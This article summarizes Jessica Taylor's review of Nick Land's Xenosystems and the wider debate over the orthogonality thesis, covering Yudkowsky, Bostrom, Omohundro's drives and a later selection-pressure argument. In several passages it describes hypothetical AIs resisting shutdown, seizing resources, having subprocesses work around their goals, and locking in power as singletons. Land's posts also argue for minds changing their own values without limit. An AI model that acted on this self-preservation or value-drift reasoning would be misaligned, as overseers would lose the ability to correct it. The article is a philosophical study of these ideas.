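# Jessica Taylor's review of Nick Land's Xenosystems and its case against the orthogonality thesis

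## The orthogonality thesis, Nick Land and Taylor's review

In September 2024 Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a long review of *Xenosystems*, a selection of blog posts by the English philosopher Nick Land. Much of the book concerns politics and metaphysics, but Taylor was most directly interested in Land's attack on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Arguments about the dangers of advanced AI often rely on this thesis. Taylor concluded that Land had defeated the informal versions, which treat intelligence as a tool for serving values that people already have. She was not convinced that he had refuted the more careful version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. She also rejected the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the thesis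 and Land's alternative, in which goals converge as intelligence grows.

### What the thesis claims

Bostrom, who named the thesis, described intelligence and final goals in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as "orthogonal axes along which possible artificial intellects can freely vary". Orthogonal axes meet at a right angle, so moving along one involves no movement along the other. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and every conceivable goal on the other, nearly every point would represent a possible mind.

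Yudkowsky distinguished two forms of the thesis. His article *Orthogonality Thesis*, on the reference site Arbital, gives the basic claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist. Taylor later called this weak orthogonality. Strong orthogonality adds that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond the computational tractability of its goal, which is roughly how hard it is to work out what actions would achieve that goal.

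Yudkowsky imagines an alien who offers a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble planning for this. They would estimate how many paperclips each policy would yield and look for policies with a high yield, and they would still remember to grow food. Yudkowsky argues that if someone who wants the money can reason this way, so can a machine that wants the paperclips themselves, and nothing else about the machine has to be distorted or inefficient.

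He says the thesis does not cover impossible goals. Nobody could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, so the lack of an agent that succeeds at this does not count against the thesis. The thesis also requires only that each possible goal have at least one suitable design, not that every design suit every goal. For example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical model of an intelligent agent, can only have goals that are functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and adapting it to pursue large diamonds in the outside world would not be easy.

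Yudkowsky also described what would make strong orthogonality false. It would be false if a machine could keep wanting paperclips only because some defect stopped it from noticing how pointless they were. A superintelligence that made paperclips for pay would not need the defect, so it could be smarter. Another problem for the thesis would be if a machine had special difficulty preserving its goal, in itself or in a successor it built, for every goal except kindness to sapient life. The thesis is most vulnerable to Land and Taylor here, since both write about what happens to goals when a mind thinks and learns.

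Both forms leave open what is likely. Weak orthogonality is very hard to refute, since a single example among all possible minds would establish it. That is enough to rebut the belief that any very intelligent machine must turn out kind, or must end up caring only about its own survival, but not enough to support a forecast. Bostrom noted that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, and Yudkowsky noted that it has no bearing on which AI systems researchers will want to build.

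Some critics think that people in the debate blur this distinction. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the move from "unfriendly superintelligence is possible" to "expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation", arguing that this exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. The LessWrong user lumpenspace made a similar distinction in 2026, in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. He granted that a brilliant machine devoted to paperclips could exist, but denied that realistic training, competition and self-modification would tend to produce one. Much of Land's case is also about what tends to survive, and such an argument can succeed without refuting weak orthogonality.

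### Final goals, drives and utility functions

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal, as a person may want a car to get to work. The standard example in this literature is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary, very intelligent machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips. Nearly everything it did would be instrumental. It would study physics, collect metal and energy, and resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it couldn't make paperclips while off.

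The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a wide range of AI systems would behave in this way. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, listed four drives as efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts it, not a felt urge. Bostrom turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, a companion to the orthogonality thesis. It holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with many different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. For Bostrom, two superintelligences could therefore behave alike for a long time and still have different final goals. Land takes the Omohundro drives to be the only real purposes.

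Taylor states much of her own disagreement in terms of a VNM agent, after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always chooses the gamble with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability:

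EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

A paperclip maximizer's utility could be the number of paperclips. It would then choose a coin flip between 300 paperclips and none over a guaranteed 100, because the coin flip has an expected value of 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 0 = 150.

One condition is that preferences must not be circular. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap it likes. It starts with A. A trader offers C in exchange for A and $1, and the agent accepts because it prefers C to A. The trader then offers B for C and another $1, and finally A for B and another $1. The agent now has A again but is $3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle, which is called a money pump. No utility function fits such an agent, since it would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

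The money pump gives an agent a reason to make its preferences consistent, and Omohundro expected self-improving systems to do so by clarifying their goals and representing them as utility functions. But any ranking without a circle will stop the losses, so the money pump gives no reason to rank A above C or C above A. Intelligence might therefore influence the form of an agent's goals while leaving much of their content open. This possibility is central to Taylor's position between Bostrom and Land.

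### Land and *Xenosystems*

Land co-founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit in the 1990s, and some call him the father of accelerationism, broadly the view that people should speed up capitalism and technological change rather than restrain them. He started the Xenosystems blog in 2013, but it later went dormant and then disappeared from the web. A smaller press published recovered posts as *Xenosystems Fragments* (2023), and Passage Publishing then released *Xenosystems* (2024), the book Taylor reviewed. The 338-page book groups the posts by theme rather than date.

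Land's publisher bills the book as "the ur-text of neoreactionary thought". Neoreaction is a loose movement, hostile to democracy and egalitarianism, that descends from the writing of Curtis Yarvin, who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. Its members are united mainly by their opposition to "the Cathedral", Yarvin's name for universities and the media, which they regard as a single system for enforcing progressive belief. Land divides the movement into religious traditionalists, ethno-nationalists and "techno-commercialists", and belongs to the last group. He wants little to do with the alt-right and criticizes white nationalism, but he writes approvingly of "human biodiversity", a label for claims about inherited differences between human populations that many critics regard as scientific racism.

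Land calls neoreaction Social Darwinist, by which he means that "Darwinian processes have no limits relative to us". In the post "Hell-Baked" he writes that everything of value "has been built in Hell". He argues that human abilities, including intelligence, came from an enormous amount of death, and that relief from this selective pressure allows degeneration. Taylor accepts that selection produced human intelligence but finds the word "hell" misleading because it suggests a zero-sum contest, and she thinks nature is harsh but not zero-sum.

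Land's political remedy is "exit", the option of leaving a social system instead of trying to win an argument inside it. The contrast between exit and "voice" comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. Land's examples range from secession to the settlement of Mars, and he thinks that "no one is owed a hearing". He values the option to leave even if no one uses it. He sees the same mechanism in capitalism and science, where firms fail and experiments rule out theories whether or not the losers agree. He takes the same attitude to goals, asking who will win when some minds choose to think without limits and others refuse.

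### How Taylor came to write the review

Taylor earned undergraduate and master's degrees in computer science at Stanford, then worked at MIRI, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. She has since continued to write about alignment, decision theory and the foundations of mathematics. She had read some of Land's earlier book *Fanged Noumena*, and over a couple of years she met several admirers of Land, who generally told her to start with Xenosystems. In a 2026 comment she credited lumpenspace with getting her to read Land, and wrote that this and their discussions had led to "the post", apparently meaning her essay *The Obliqueness Thesis* rather than the review. The review appeared on LessWrong, a forum where much discussion of AI risk takes place, on 16 September 2024, and the essay followed on 19 September. The LessWrong entry for the review links to Taylor's own blog,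 so the blog version was online by the 16th. Taylor uses the name jessicata on the forum, and an audio edition of jessicata's *Book review* (2024) is dated 17 September.

Taylor discusses Land's posts in her own order rather than that of the book or the blog. She starts with neoreaction and the Cathedral, then moves through exit to economics, and from there to what Land calls "the Outside", meaning whatever lies beyond a society's or a mind's current concepts. She then turns to his posts on orthogonality. Up to this point she mostly summarizes one post at a time, with her objections in passing. She argues more in the next two sections. In one, she looks for contradictions in Land's thought, and asks in particular whether a government that learned well enough could end the Darwinian competition he considers limitless. In the other, she explains her own view of orthogonality and what it means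 for the politics of AI.

This order reflects what she thinks the book is good for. Early in the review she names its "thorough philosophical realism" as the main payoff, and in the conclusion she names the Will-to-Think, Land's term for the drive to think and improve one's thinking even where this may change one's values. By realism she means understanding a problem before proposing solutions, and accepting that whether an idea works depends on the world rather than on agreement among people. For Taylor the two are closely related, since the Will-to-Think applies the same attitude to one's own values. She thinks the book's realism makes it easier to criticize, because its claims are definite enough to be wrong.

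### Taylor and other readers on Land's politics

*A Primer on Neo-Reaction*, a review of the book in the conservative religious magazine First Things, opens with the reviewer reading Land's scenes of future collapse while Los Angeles burned. Taylor is "untroubled" by the book's politics. She argues that someone as averse to mass movements as Land can hardly pose a political threat, "except very indirectly", and his realism lets her treat the views she thinks wrong as ordinary disagreements. Land's tone, with its phrases that set readers on edge, had put her off before more than his literal meaning did. She accepts the label of neoreactionary in Land's minimal sense, while noting that she has only ever voted Democrat.

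Taylor's argument about mass movements is weaker than she makes it sound. Ideas can reach government through a few well-placed people without a mass movement, and her review quotes JD Vance on being "plugged into a lot of weird, right-wing subcultures". Her other reason is stronger. Whether a mind's goals depend on its intelligence is a separate question from whether democracy is good, so a reader can accept Land's answer to either one and reject his answer to the other.

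Many LessWrong readers were less patient. After Taylor's two posts, lumpenspace published a compendium of Land's writing on orthogonality on the site, beginning with "Hell-Baked". One commenter called it a propaganda pamphlet. He complained that the opening denies that the movement is fascist, embraces Social Darwinism as a better label and claims that many educated people secretly agree, and that none of this bears on orthogonality. Another saw a mixture of "edgy dark politics with poetic obscurantism". Others thought that the forum punishes anything strange, or upvoted the post because they felt accelerationism needs better critics.

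Some of the reaction may be due to the compendium more than to Land, because its wording is not always his. Taylor quotes him on "a vast butcher's yard of unbounded carnage", but the compendium has "a vast charnel ground", and it paraphrases long stretches of his main essay on the Will-to-Think. Several readers also had trouble telling the editor's words from Land's. The commenter who complained of propaganda also objected to the reasoning, which better wording would not fix. Land keeps pointing to instrumental goals that any intelligent being would have, which defenders of orthogonality already accept, but in this commenter's view he never explains why a superintelligence would give up its final goal for them.

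## Land's Will-to-Think argument and where Taylor agreed

Land tries to answer that complaint in four short posts: "Against Orthogonality", "Stupid Monsters", "More thought" and "Will-to-Think". He starts with a claim about where goals come from and ends with one about what people should want. Taylor finds the argument about machines weak, but she accepts most of the argument about people.

### Where goals come from

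In "Against Orthogonality", Land criticizes Michael Anissimov, a neoreactionary who had worked at MIRI, for treating intelligence as a tool for values that come from outside it. Land starts from the Omohundro drives, which his opponents also accept, and claims that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He argues that nature has never produced a final value "except through hypertrophy", or overgrowth, "of an instrumental value". On this view, parental love began as a means of passing on genes and grew until parents wanted their children's welfare for its own sake.

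The blogger Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, finds the evolutionary claim plausible. But Land adds that nobody has the slightest prospect of finding a purpose outside nature, which Pollack calls a statement of faith. Pollack also makes a secular objection. If nature contains no higher purpose, he argues, he can choose any goal he likes, including the health and happiness of human societies, and is not obliged to choose intelligence.

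The evolutionary claim also conflicts with Land's conclusion. If parental love began as a means and became an end, the claim explains how people came to have final goals beyond the Omohundro drives, rather than showing that they lack them. One LessWrong commenter made a similar point about behavior. If an agent wants to preserve its commitment to bringing about some outcome as part of itself, it will act just like an agent with that outcome as a final goal, and the Omohundro drives alone would not lead every agent to pursue that outcome.

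Land expects readers to object that humanity is doomed if machines follow only these drives. He replies, correctly, that this doesn't show the claim is false. Taylor reports the essay with little comment and says it isn't Land's strongest argument.

### Minds that act on themselves

In "Stupid Monsters", Land asks whether a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is possible. He thinks any advanced intelligence must be "a volitionally self-reflexive entity", meaning that its thinking acts on itself, including on what it wants. It would therefore examine its goal as well as the means of achieving it. He thinks a command from outside could not survive this examination, because "there can be no production of thinking without production of a will-to-think".

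Land's evidence is that earlier attempts to control minds failed. Natural selection did not make humans want to maximize copies of their genes, and Moses did not bind people to his commandments in the long run. Land also notes that large, autonomous brains appeared very late in the history of life, and infers that they were hard for evolution to control. In 2026, a LessWrong commenter suggested simpler explanations: brains use a lot of energy, extra brainpower may bring diminishing returns, and an animal that cannot learn from a social group has to invent most things for itself. Taylor had no strong opinion on the biology but guessed that the commenter was closer to the truth.

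Yudkowsky uses the same failure of evolution as evidence that people will find it hard to give a machine the goal they intend. Both uses are reasonable, but the example only supports the claim that minds drift away from their maker's goal, not any claim about where they end up. People who ignore the interests of their genes have taken up monastic life, chess and stamp collecting, and many show no great interest in becoming more intelligent.

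Taylor did not find "Stupid Monsters" a strong argument that a paperclip maximizer is impossible. In the 2026 discussion she offered a more modest reading. To be intelligent, a system has to decide to think, so no other drive can be allowed to defeat its drive to think, but thinking need not be its final goal. She also described how a goal might lose control of a mind. One part of a mind might score possible futures by a simple rule, such as the number of paperclips. If that part stays simple while the other parts become smarter, they could develop their own drives and learn to work around it. Taylor presents this as a possibility that depends on how the mind is built.

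In "More thought", Land appeals to the Confucian ideal of self-cultivation, people working on their own character and desires. He argues that a slave is not a full intelligence, and that "Intelligence, to become anything, has to be a value for itself". Taylor thinks this is true of humans over short periods, because people who don't value thinking are unlikely to do much of it. But she finds it hard to rule out a VNM agent that keeps facts and values separate. Such an agent would already think a great deal, and a little more reflection would hardly change what it did.

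Taylor later gave the example of a paperclip maximizer that might spend most of the universe's history improving its intelligence and start making paperclips only near the end. She called it an edge case for Land, since the machine would have the Will-to-Think for a very long time but would put a limit on it. The example is more damaging to Land's argument than an edge case, because a machine that values thought only as a means is exactly what defenders of orthogonality have in mind.

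### The diagonal

Taylor thinks "Will-to-Think" is probably Land's best essay against orthogonality. In it, he responds to a writer called Nyan, who had distinguished between the possibility, feasibility and desirability of an unconstrained intelligence explosion. In an intelligence explosion, a machine improves its own intelligence and uses the improvement to make further ones. Nyan wondered if Land simply had a moral objection to humans selfishly imposing their direction on Pythia, Land's name for unconstrained superhuman intelligence.

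Land thinks the disagreement goes back to David Hume, who wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". For Hume, reason can find the means to an end but cannot supply the end. Hume's sentence combines a claim about how minds work with a claim about how they should work. The informal versions of orthogonality that Taylor thinks Land defeated are mostly claims of the second kind. Someone can reject those and still believe that a superintelligence with any goal could exist.

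In *Anthropol*, a lecture course on AI risk, Land (2015) took his idea of a diagonal from the mathematician Georg Cantor and the philosopher Immanuel Kant. Cantor showed that no list can contain every infinite string of digits. For any such list, one can write a string that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit and so on, so the new string cannot be on the list. Kant distinguished analytic statements, which are true by virtue of their concepts, from synthetic ones, which are not. He also distinguished a priori truths, which people can know without experience, from a posteriori truths, which require it. He argued that some truths are both synthetic and a priori, although many had assumed that the two distinctions coincide.

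Land wanted to follow Kant's example by challenging the division between intelligence and motivation. The Will-to-Think is a motive, but its aim is thinking, so it seems to belong on both sides. This is a good reason to doubt that the division is clean. But an intelligent mind can still have motives less closely connected to intelligence, just as there were still ordinary empirical truths after Kant's discovery.

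### The two Gandhi pills

In Yudkowsky's original thought experiment, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he does not want people to die and can foresee that he would kill some if he took it. Similarly, an agent would usually protect its goals because a future in which it wants something else is likely to go badly by the standards of its present goals.

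This is a difficulty for Land's use of the Omohundro drives. The summary of his lectures lists preserving one's present goals as one of these drives. If that drive is one of the only real purposes, a mind that follows them has a reason to resist the changes Land expects.

Land objects that the original pill is "more of an obstacle than an aid to thought", because the thought experiment starts with a fixed commitment against murder and is only about how to protect it. He replaces it with a pill that would "vastly enhance" Gandhi's cognitive abilities. This pill might also change what Gandhi wants, even radically, in ways he cannot predict, because only someone who has taken it can think the changes through. For Land, the wish to take it is the Will-to-Think. He asks whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing, and calls any answer other than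 no "self-destructively contradictory, and actually (historically) unsustainable".

He argues for each half of that phrase. He says the contradiction arises because people cannot agree to think about whether to obey the Will-to-Think "without already deciding", since anyone who considers the question has begun to obey. In the historical argument, some people choose to think and others refuse, and Land asks "Who's going to win?" He adds that only the thinkers can work through the problem without undermining their own position. He concludes that whatever people consistently want "leads through Pythia", so Pythia is what they really want.

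### What Taylor accepts

Taylor says she would take Land's pill. She thinks values that people have reflected on are obviously better than values they have not. If people have never reflected on their values, she argues, their idea of those values is garbage, and it would be stupid to make it the permanent goal of a powerful machine. Making reflected values permanent would still be dangerous. She compares the result to the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which an enchanted broom keeps fetching water long after anyone wants more.

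Taylor's main argument is that unreflected values cannot include preferences about things an agent is unable to represent. She asks how a rabbit would prefer stars to be arranged into computronium, matter organized to compute as efficiently as possible. The rabbit has no answer because it cannot represent the alternatives. Taylor thinks people are in a similar position toward much of the universe, whose physics they do not fully know. They have "proto-values", which only thinking can develop into coherent preferences about it. She allows that the older machinery of the brain might hold more stable values than those people express in words, but argues that if this machinery never changes, it cannot have preferences about anything that takes thought to represent.

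This is a strong argument against treating "human values" as a finished list that a machine could carry out, but a weaker reason to trust whatever values thinking produces. Simple values can rule out some futures even when they cannot rank the rest. The rabbit, for example, has no opinion about stars, but it would be worse off if someone enclosed the Sun and the grass died.

Another question is what makes reflected values better. If thinking corrects a factual mistake or removes a contradiction, people can welcome the change by their own earlier standards. Larger changes are harder to judge. Taylor's example of thinking leading people to question their morality is the philosopher Peter Singer, who rejects much of ordinary morality for utilitarian reasons. Singer would presumably call this progress, but many defenders of ordinary morality, who have also thought about it, would call it a mistake.

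Taylor applies this to humans, not to hypothetical VNM superintelligences, which could already have coherent preferences about stars. She also doesn't think the Will-to-Think has to replace other values, as long as those values motivate thinking. For instance, a person who admits to wanting friends may think better than one who pretends to care only about ideas.

### What different superintelligences would want first

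Taylor also argues that advanced minds with very different goals would agree about a great deal. In her view, a friendly AI, one whose values extend those humans would reach on reflection, and a paperclip maximizer would both want to turn most of the Earth into computronium. Both would replace biological life with simulations or tiny machines, speed up the collection of the Sun's energy, and soon send self-copying probes across the galaxy. They would disagree about whether the probes should eventually build a roughly human utopia or enormous structures of paperclips. Taylor calls this a dispute over "luxury consumerism" that would probably matter only after millions of years.

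This gives Land some support, since the early plans of both machines would look more like the Omohundro drives than anything in ordinary politics. But Bostrom already accepted that agents with different final goals would pursue similar means. Similar means also don't make the machines allies, because two machines that seek the Sun's energy have a reason to fight over it.

The delay of millions of years is also doubtful from a human point of view. In a comment under the review, Taylor wrote that a friendly AI might still take humans apart, but scan them into a simulation and augment them. She gave this as an example of far-future luxury consumerism. But a machine would have to scan people before it destroyed their bodies, and by her own account both machines would convert the Earth early, so the difference between the two would matter almost at once to anyone alive at the time.

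### Is the pill a yes-or-no choice?

Land describes Gandhi's choice as a "Boolean dilemma" in which he can only take the pill or refuse it. A LessWrong commenter who read the original posts after Taylor's review thought this was plainly false. The commenter argued that Gandhi could look for other ways to become more intelligent and choose the one least likely to subvert his values. He could also first study metaethics to better understand what preserving his values would mean, or try to work out which methods of thinking lead to correct philosophical conclusions.

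Taylor agreed that Land is overconfident and that the pill is unrealistic, but replied that the alternatives have the same effect, because thinking hard about metaethics will in practice change a person's values too. The commenter disagreed, saying that some people study metaethics, conclude that there are no objective moral facts, and decide to keep their values. The commenter thought these people were also overconfident, but that their example shows nobody yet knows whether correct thinking about metaethics must change one's values.

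Another participant defended Land by shifting the argument from thinking to intelligence. From thermostat to mosquito, rat, chimp and human, curiosity and the desire for complexity seem to grow with intelligence, and each stage has values that the one below could not understand. But these examples differ in much more than intelligence. All except the thermostat are products of evolution, so they are a poor guide to minds that people design. The comparison also doesn't show how a single mind changes as it becomes smarter, which Gandhi needs to know.

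A commenter on the compendium of Land's posts said they could learn most new mathematics without any change in their own values. They reported that some thoughts did change some of their values, but that they generally endorsed these changes based on their more abstract and stable values.

A better version of the choice would let Gandhi take a small dose, see what has changed, and then decide whether to take another. Land's pill rules this out because Gandhi can't assess its effects until he has taken it. Small doses are also risky, since a series of changes that each look acceptable could leave him with values he would have rejected at the start. Taylor is probably right that Gandhi can't become much wiser with a guarantee that nothing he cares about will change. But the commenter's objection still defeats the dilemma as Land states it, because some routes are much less risky than others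 and Gandhi can use his intelligence to choose among them.

### Does thinking outrank other values?

Land's claim that people cannot deliberate about thinking without already having chosen it is true in a limited sense. Deliberation is a kind of thinking, so anyone who weighs the question relies on thought, but it doesn't follow that they must want as much thought as possible. A patient can use her eyes to read about a risky operation to improve her eyesight and then decide against it without contradicting herself. Gandhi can likewise think carefully about the pill and decline it.

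The same problem affects Land's question about what people trust above intelligence. Someone can trust intelligence as a guide without making it their goal. Gandhi could answer that he trusts nothing more than intelligence, then use it to predict that the pill might make him stop caring about human life. Land's conclusion about Pythia makes a similar jump from means to end. Even if people did need superhuman intelligence to get everything they want, they might want it only for that purpose.

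The argument does succeed against a blanket refusal to examine one's values. A person who gives reasons for refusing has already begun to examine them, and without reasons has no way to tell whether they are worth protecting. Taylor's recommendation is close to this. In reply to a reader, she wrote that people should think about what is valuable and trust the values they reach on reflection more than their current ones, rather than be scared of losing the current ones. She described this as optional, though she agreed with Land that people who decline will be at a competitive disadvantage in the long run.

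Taylor thinks that people with the Will-to-Think have an obvious advantage in a conflict, but it may take time to appear because they may not be ready for combat. They tend to doubt the simple distinction between self and other, and they avoid aggression unless they have strong evidence that there is no thought on the other side. She adds that open truth-seeking and careful ethics make it hard to prepare for a fight. She expects that enough thought would overcome these problems, but that there is "a hump in the middle" where a moderately thoughtful group might lose to a less thoughtful one.

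Even if the thinkers win, Land still needs to show that they won because they valued thought for its own sake. An army that funds research only to defeat its enemies also thinks, and it can readily prepare for combat.

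## Where Taylor disagreed with Land and with Bostrom

Taylor was closer to Yudkowsky than to Land on whether a paperclip maximizer could exist. She saw no good reason to doubt that something very close to a VNM agent with a fixed utility function is theoretically possible, and she asked how anything would defeat one that already existed. She was much less sure that anyone could build one, or that one is likely to appear.

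### Possible but hard to build

Taylor's doubts about building a paperclip maximizer come more from MIRI's research than from Land. She writes that this research shows how hard it is to keep a machine's final goals separate from its instrumental ones. A machine that searches for good plans may create a smaller process that also plans and has its own goals. Taylor calls such processes "optimization daemons" and thinks they would take over in a badly designed system. Someone trying to build a paperclip maximizer might therefore end up with a powerful machine with a different goal. Taylor finds it even harder to imagine how a machine with a utility function chosen by humans could emerge from a realistic world of many competing agents.

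These problems make a paperclip maximizer less likely but not impossible. Taylor also thinks Land mostly argued against the informal versions of the thesis, which he met among neoreactionaries. She considers these worth refuting because they are the most common. Land did discuss Bostrom, whose arguments Taylor didn't find very convincing. But Yudkowsky wrote his Arbital article after Land's posts, so Land could not have answered it in them.

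One of Yudkowsky's arguments is that if it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and the claim that none of them wants paperclips has to be true of every one. He admits that this argument would work equally well for almost any property of a mind.

Yudkowsky argues that caring only about paperclips would not make a sufficiently intelligent machine neglect electromagnetism and fall behind more curious rivals. Anyone who sees that studying electromagnetism would help has thought of a better way to make paperclips, and the machine would think of it too. He also argues that the machine doesn't need any mistaken belief about right and wrong, because it only has to answer factual questions. Defining "intelligence" to exclude such a machine would not make it less powerful.

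Yudkowsky adds that there are formulas for agents that pursue any given goal, though these imaginary agents are larger than their environments and use huge amounts of computing power. He knows of no reason why realistic versions could exist of agents that want happiness but not of agents that want paperclips. Taylor's argument against Bostrom is also about the difference between ideal agents and those with limited computing power.

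### The argument against Bostrom

Taylor treats each goal on Bostrom's graph as a VNM utility function and considers which agents could have one. Such an agent is safe from every money pump. To be that safe, it would have to find every inconsistency in its preferences and beliefs, which is computationally hard. Taylor says this is hard for the same reason as being a perfect Bayesian, an agent whose beliefs always obey the laws of probability.

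For example, suppose an agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a certain mathematical statement is true, and 60 cents for a similar ticket on a second statement. If the second statement is equivalent to the negation of the first, though not obviously so, exactly one ticket will pay. The agent spends $1.20 and gets back $1, so it is sure to lose 20 cents. It could avoid the loss by noticing how the statements are related, but this might require a very long proof, and no agent with limited time can find every such proof.

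Agents therefore come close to VNM preferences only when they are very intelligent. Less intelligent agents tend to have less consistent preferences. Since preferences vary with intelligence in this way, Taylor concludes that the two are not orthogonal and that Bostrom's metaphor is bad.

The argument shows that the consistency of an agent's goals depends on its intelligence, but the debate about paperclip maximizers is mostly about what those goals are. One simple agent might have a confused desire for paperclips, and another for staples. Both should become less confused as they become more intelligent, but the argument gives no reason to think that they will come to want the same thing. It removes many of the points at low intelligence on Bostrom's graph, because simple agents do not have complete utility functions, but none at high intelligence, where weak orthogonality applies. Bostrom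 had also allowed that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, so he and Taylor disagree less than her wording suggests.

Becoming consistent can still change what an agent wants, since an agent with circular preferences has to give up at least one of them. An agent with many such conflicts might change a great deal as it resolved them, and two copies of it could resolve them differently.

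### Free parameters and the diagonal

Taylor uses the same theory against Land's diagonal view that final goals converge to a point as intelligence grows. Even a perfectly consistent agent has free parameters that consistency does not settle, most obviously its utility function. For example, a paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer can both be immune to money pumps.

Some beliefs are also free. Evidence should bring intelligent agents to agree about most things, but no one can test every proposition. Taylor's examples include undecidable mathematical statements, which a given set of axioms can neither prove nor disprove. An agent might have to choose a probability for such a statement in order to act, and it could lose money if it later changed that probability too much. In a comment on *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor adds that logical induction, an algorithm for assigning probabilities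 to mathematical statements, leaves further free parameters even in the limit.

Taylor briefly refers to "Bayes/VNM duality" in answer to a possible objection, that only beliefs change with intelligence while values stay orthogonal to it. An agent weighs each outcome by multiplying its probability by its utility, so different beliefs and values can lead to the same choices. Suppose one agent thinks rain and sun are equally likely tomorrow but values a paperclip made in the rain twice as much as one made in the sun. Another thinks rain is twice as likely but values all paperclips equally. Both give twice as much weight to paperclips made in the rain, and they would still agree after updating on the same forecast. An observer could not separate their beliefs from their values by looking at their choices.

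Taylor thinks that "orthogonal" and "diagonal" are both wrong. She suggests some angle between 0 and 90 degrees, or perhaps a different metaphor. She does not expect the free parameters to preserve human values as they are. She told one reader that an AI with reflectively stable values would not have human-looking values, because human values are not reflectively stable. A friendly AI would have values close to human values, or extended from them.

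This argument defeats the claim that reason alone leads every mind to the same goal. But Land could reply that competition eliminates most of the goals a rational mind could have. The VNM theorem does not predict which agents will survive, and Land's question "Who's going to win?" suggests that his concern is survival.

Taylor uses Land's theory of government to question whether such competition has to continue. Land builds on Yarvin's idea that a chief executive should run a state like a corporation, and he treats governments as experiments in which successful regimes learn and others split or collapse. Taylor argues that if this theory is not effective, Land is wrong about government. If it is effective, people could use it to design a regime that imitates natural selection internally, learning what would succeed without having to fight or fall apart. People could still leave, but they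 would do no better outside and would lose the benefits of scale. The regime could therefore become a singleton, a single power with no effective rivals. It would not need an initial utility function, because its priorities could emerge from market-like competition among its parts. It could settle disputes by simulating a split, without exposing itself to severe money pumps. A more effective theory of government would therefore give people less reason to accept Land's Social Darwinism. Taylor admits that it is easy to declare victory too early, and the argument requires a regime that learns faster than anything outside it.

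### The argument from selection

In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, lumpenspace draws on Taylor's work for support but takes a position closer to Land's than hers is. He doesn't expect a reflective, self-improving intelligence to keep a simple final goal it acquired in training. He thinks competition favors agents that value intelligence itself, keep their options open and improve their understanding of the world. The "strong orthogonality" in his title differs from Yudkowsky's, which is about the difficulty of designing an agent. He also uses the clearer phrase "empirical orthogonality".

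His main argument is that pursuing a simple goal takes extra compute. A paperclip maximizer's ontology, its account of what kinds of things exist, would change as it learned more physics, and each time it would have to work out what now counted as a paperclip. It would also have to keep valuing paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of training, and to refuse changes to itself that would make it more competitive. He grants that the machine could do all this, and that it could pursue science and computing power "for now" without valuing them for their own sake. But he thinks the extra work could make it lose to rivals without these burdens.

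He does not estimate the penalty, and it could be small. A machine could put off deciding exactly what counts as a paperclip until it had defeated its rivals. Its rivals would also have to decide what counts as intelligence when their ontologies changed. One commenter pointed out that there are endless ways to become more intelligent, including more mathematics "in more and more different flavors and directions". Agents that all valued intelligence could therefore still disagree about what to do with the universe.

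lumpenspace also argues from human history. A drive to explore the next valley became an effort to map the cosmic microwave background, and the desire for status produced rockets and category theory. A commenter objected that physics students don't change their taste in art or stop having sex after learning quantum mechanics, which is a large change in ontology. lumpenspace asked if this meant that a college course makes students orders of magnitude smarter. The commenter answered that, if so, it is the increase in intelligence that changes goals, not the change in ontology. Another commenter noted that gaining or losing belief in God can change a person's goals a great deal. These examples suggest that a new ontology matters most when it removes the thing a person cares about. Quantum mechanics doesn't remove paperclips.

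He finds it contradictory that a machine could be "reflective enough to conquer the board" but never notice that its goal was an accident of training. A commenter replied that the machine would notice and not care, and that he still cared about his own values even though he knew they came from evolution.

### Locking in a goal

lumpenspace considers lock-in the strongest objection to his view. A machine with a simple goal might only have to win once, after which it could disable its rivals and stop becoming wiser. He replies that keeping control would remain a very hard problem. The machine would have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its descendants, and "Paranoia at a cosmic scale is just another massive cognitive sink."

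A commenter suggested that becoming a singleton might not be so hard, because the largest powers on Earth have controlled a growing share of its resources. In reply, lumpenspace argued that even a power that controlled its whole domain would not escape selection. His examples included Rome and the British Empire. The British Empire helped produce the Industrial Revolution, then stagnated and broke up, and its parts went on competing.

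But these empires had foreign rivals and subjects with aims of their own. A machine that could make exact copies of itself might have neither problem. It might also need great intelligence to stay in control, yet want that intelligence only for the sake of paperclips. A commenter on a draft of the essay thought the whole question depends on whether a singleton could keep its goal stable. The commenter thought this was impossible for some goals, which may contain hidden contradictions, but possible for easy or narrow ones, given enough time, money and power.

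lumpenspace lists several results that would count against him:

- Increasingly capable models keep their exact training targets through major changes in ontology.
- Self-modifying systems protect arbitrary goals and do not drift toward expanding their options.
- Agents that optimize for intelligence routinely lose to agents with narrow goals in complex environments.
- Reflection does not tend to unsettle the parochial goals of humans or AI systems.
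- A singleton locks in a simple goal before selection can act. He says this would make his view less comforting even if he were right in the long run.

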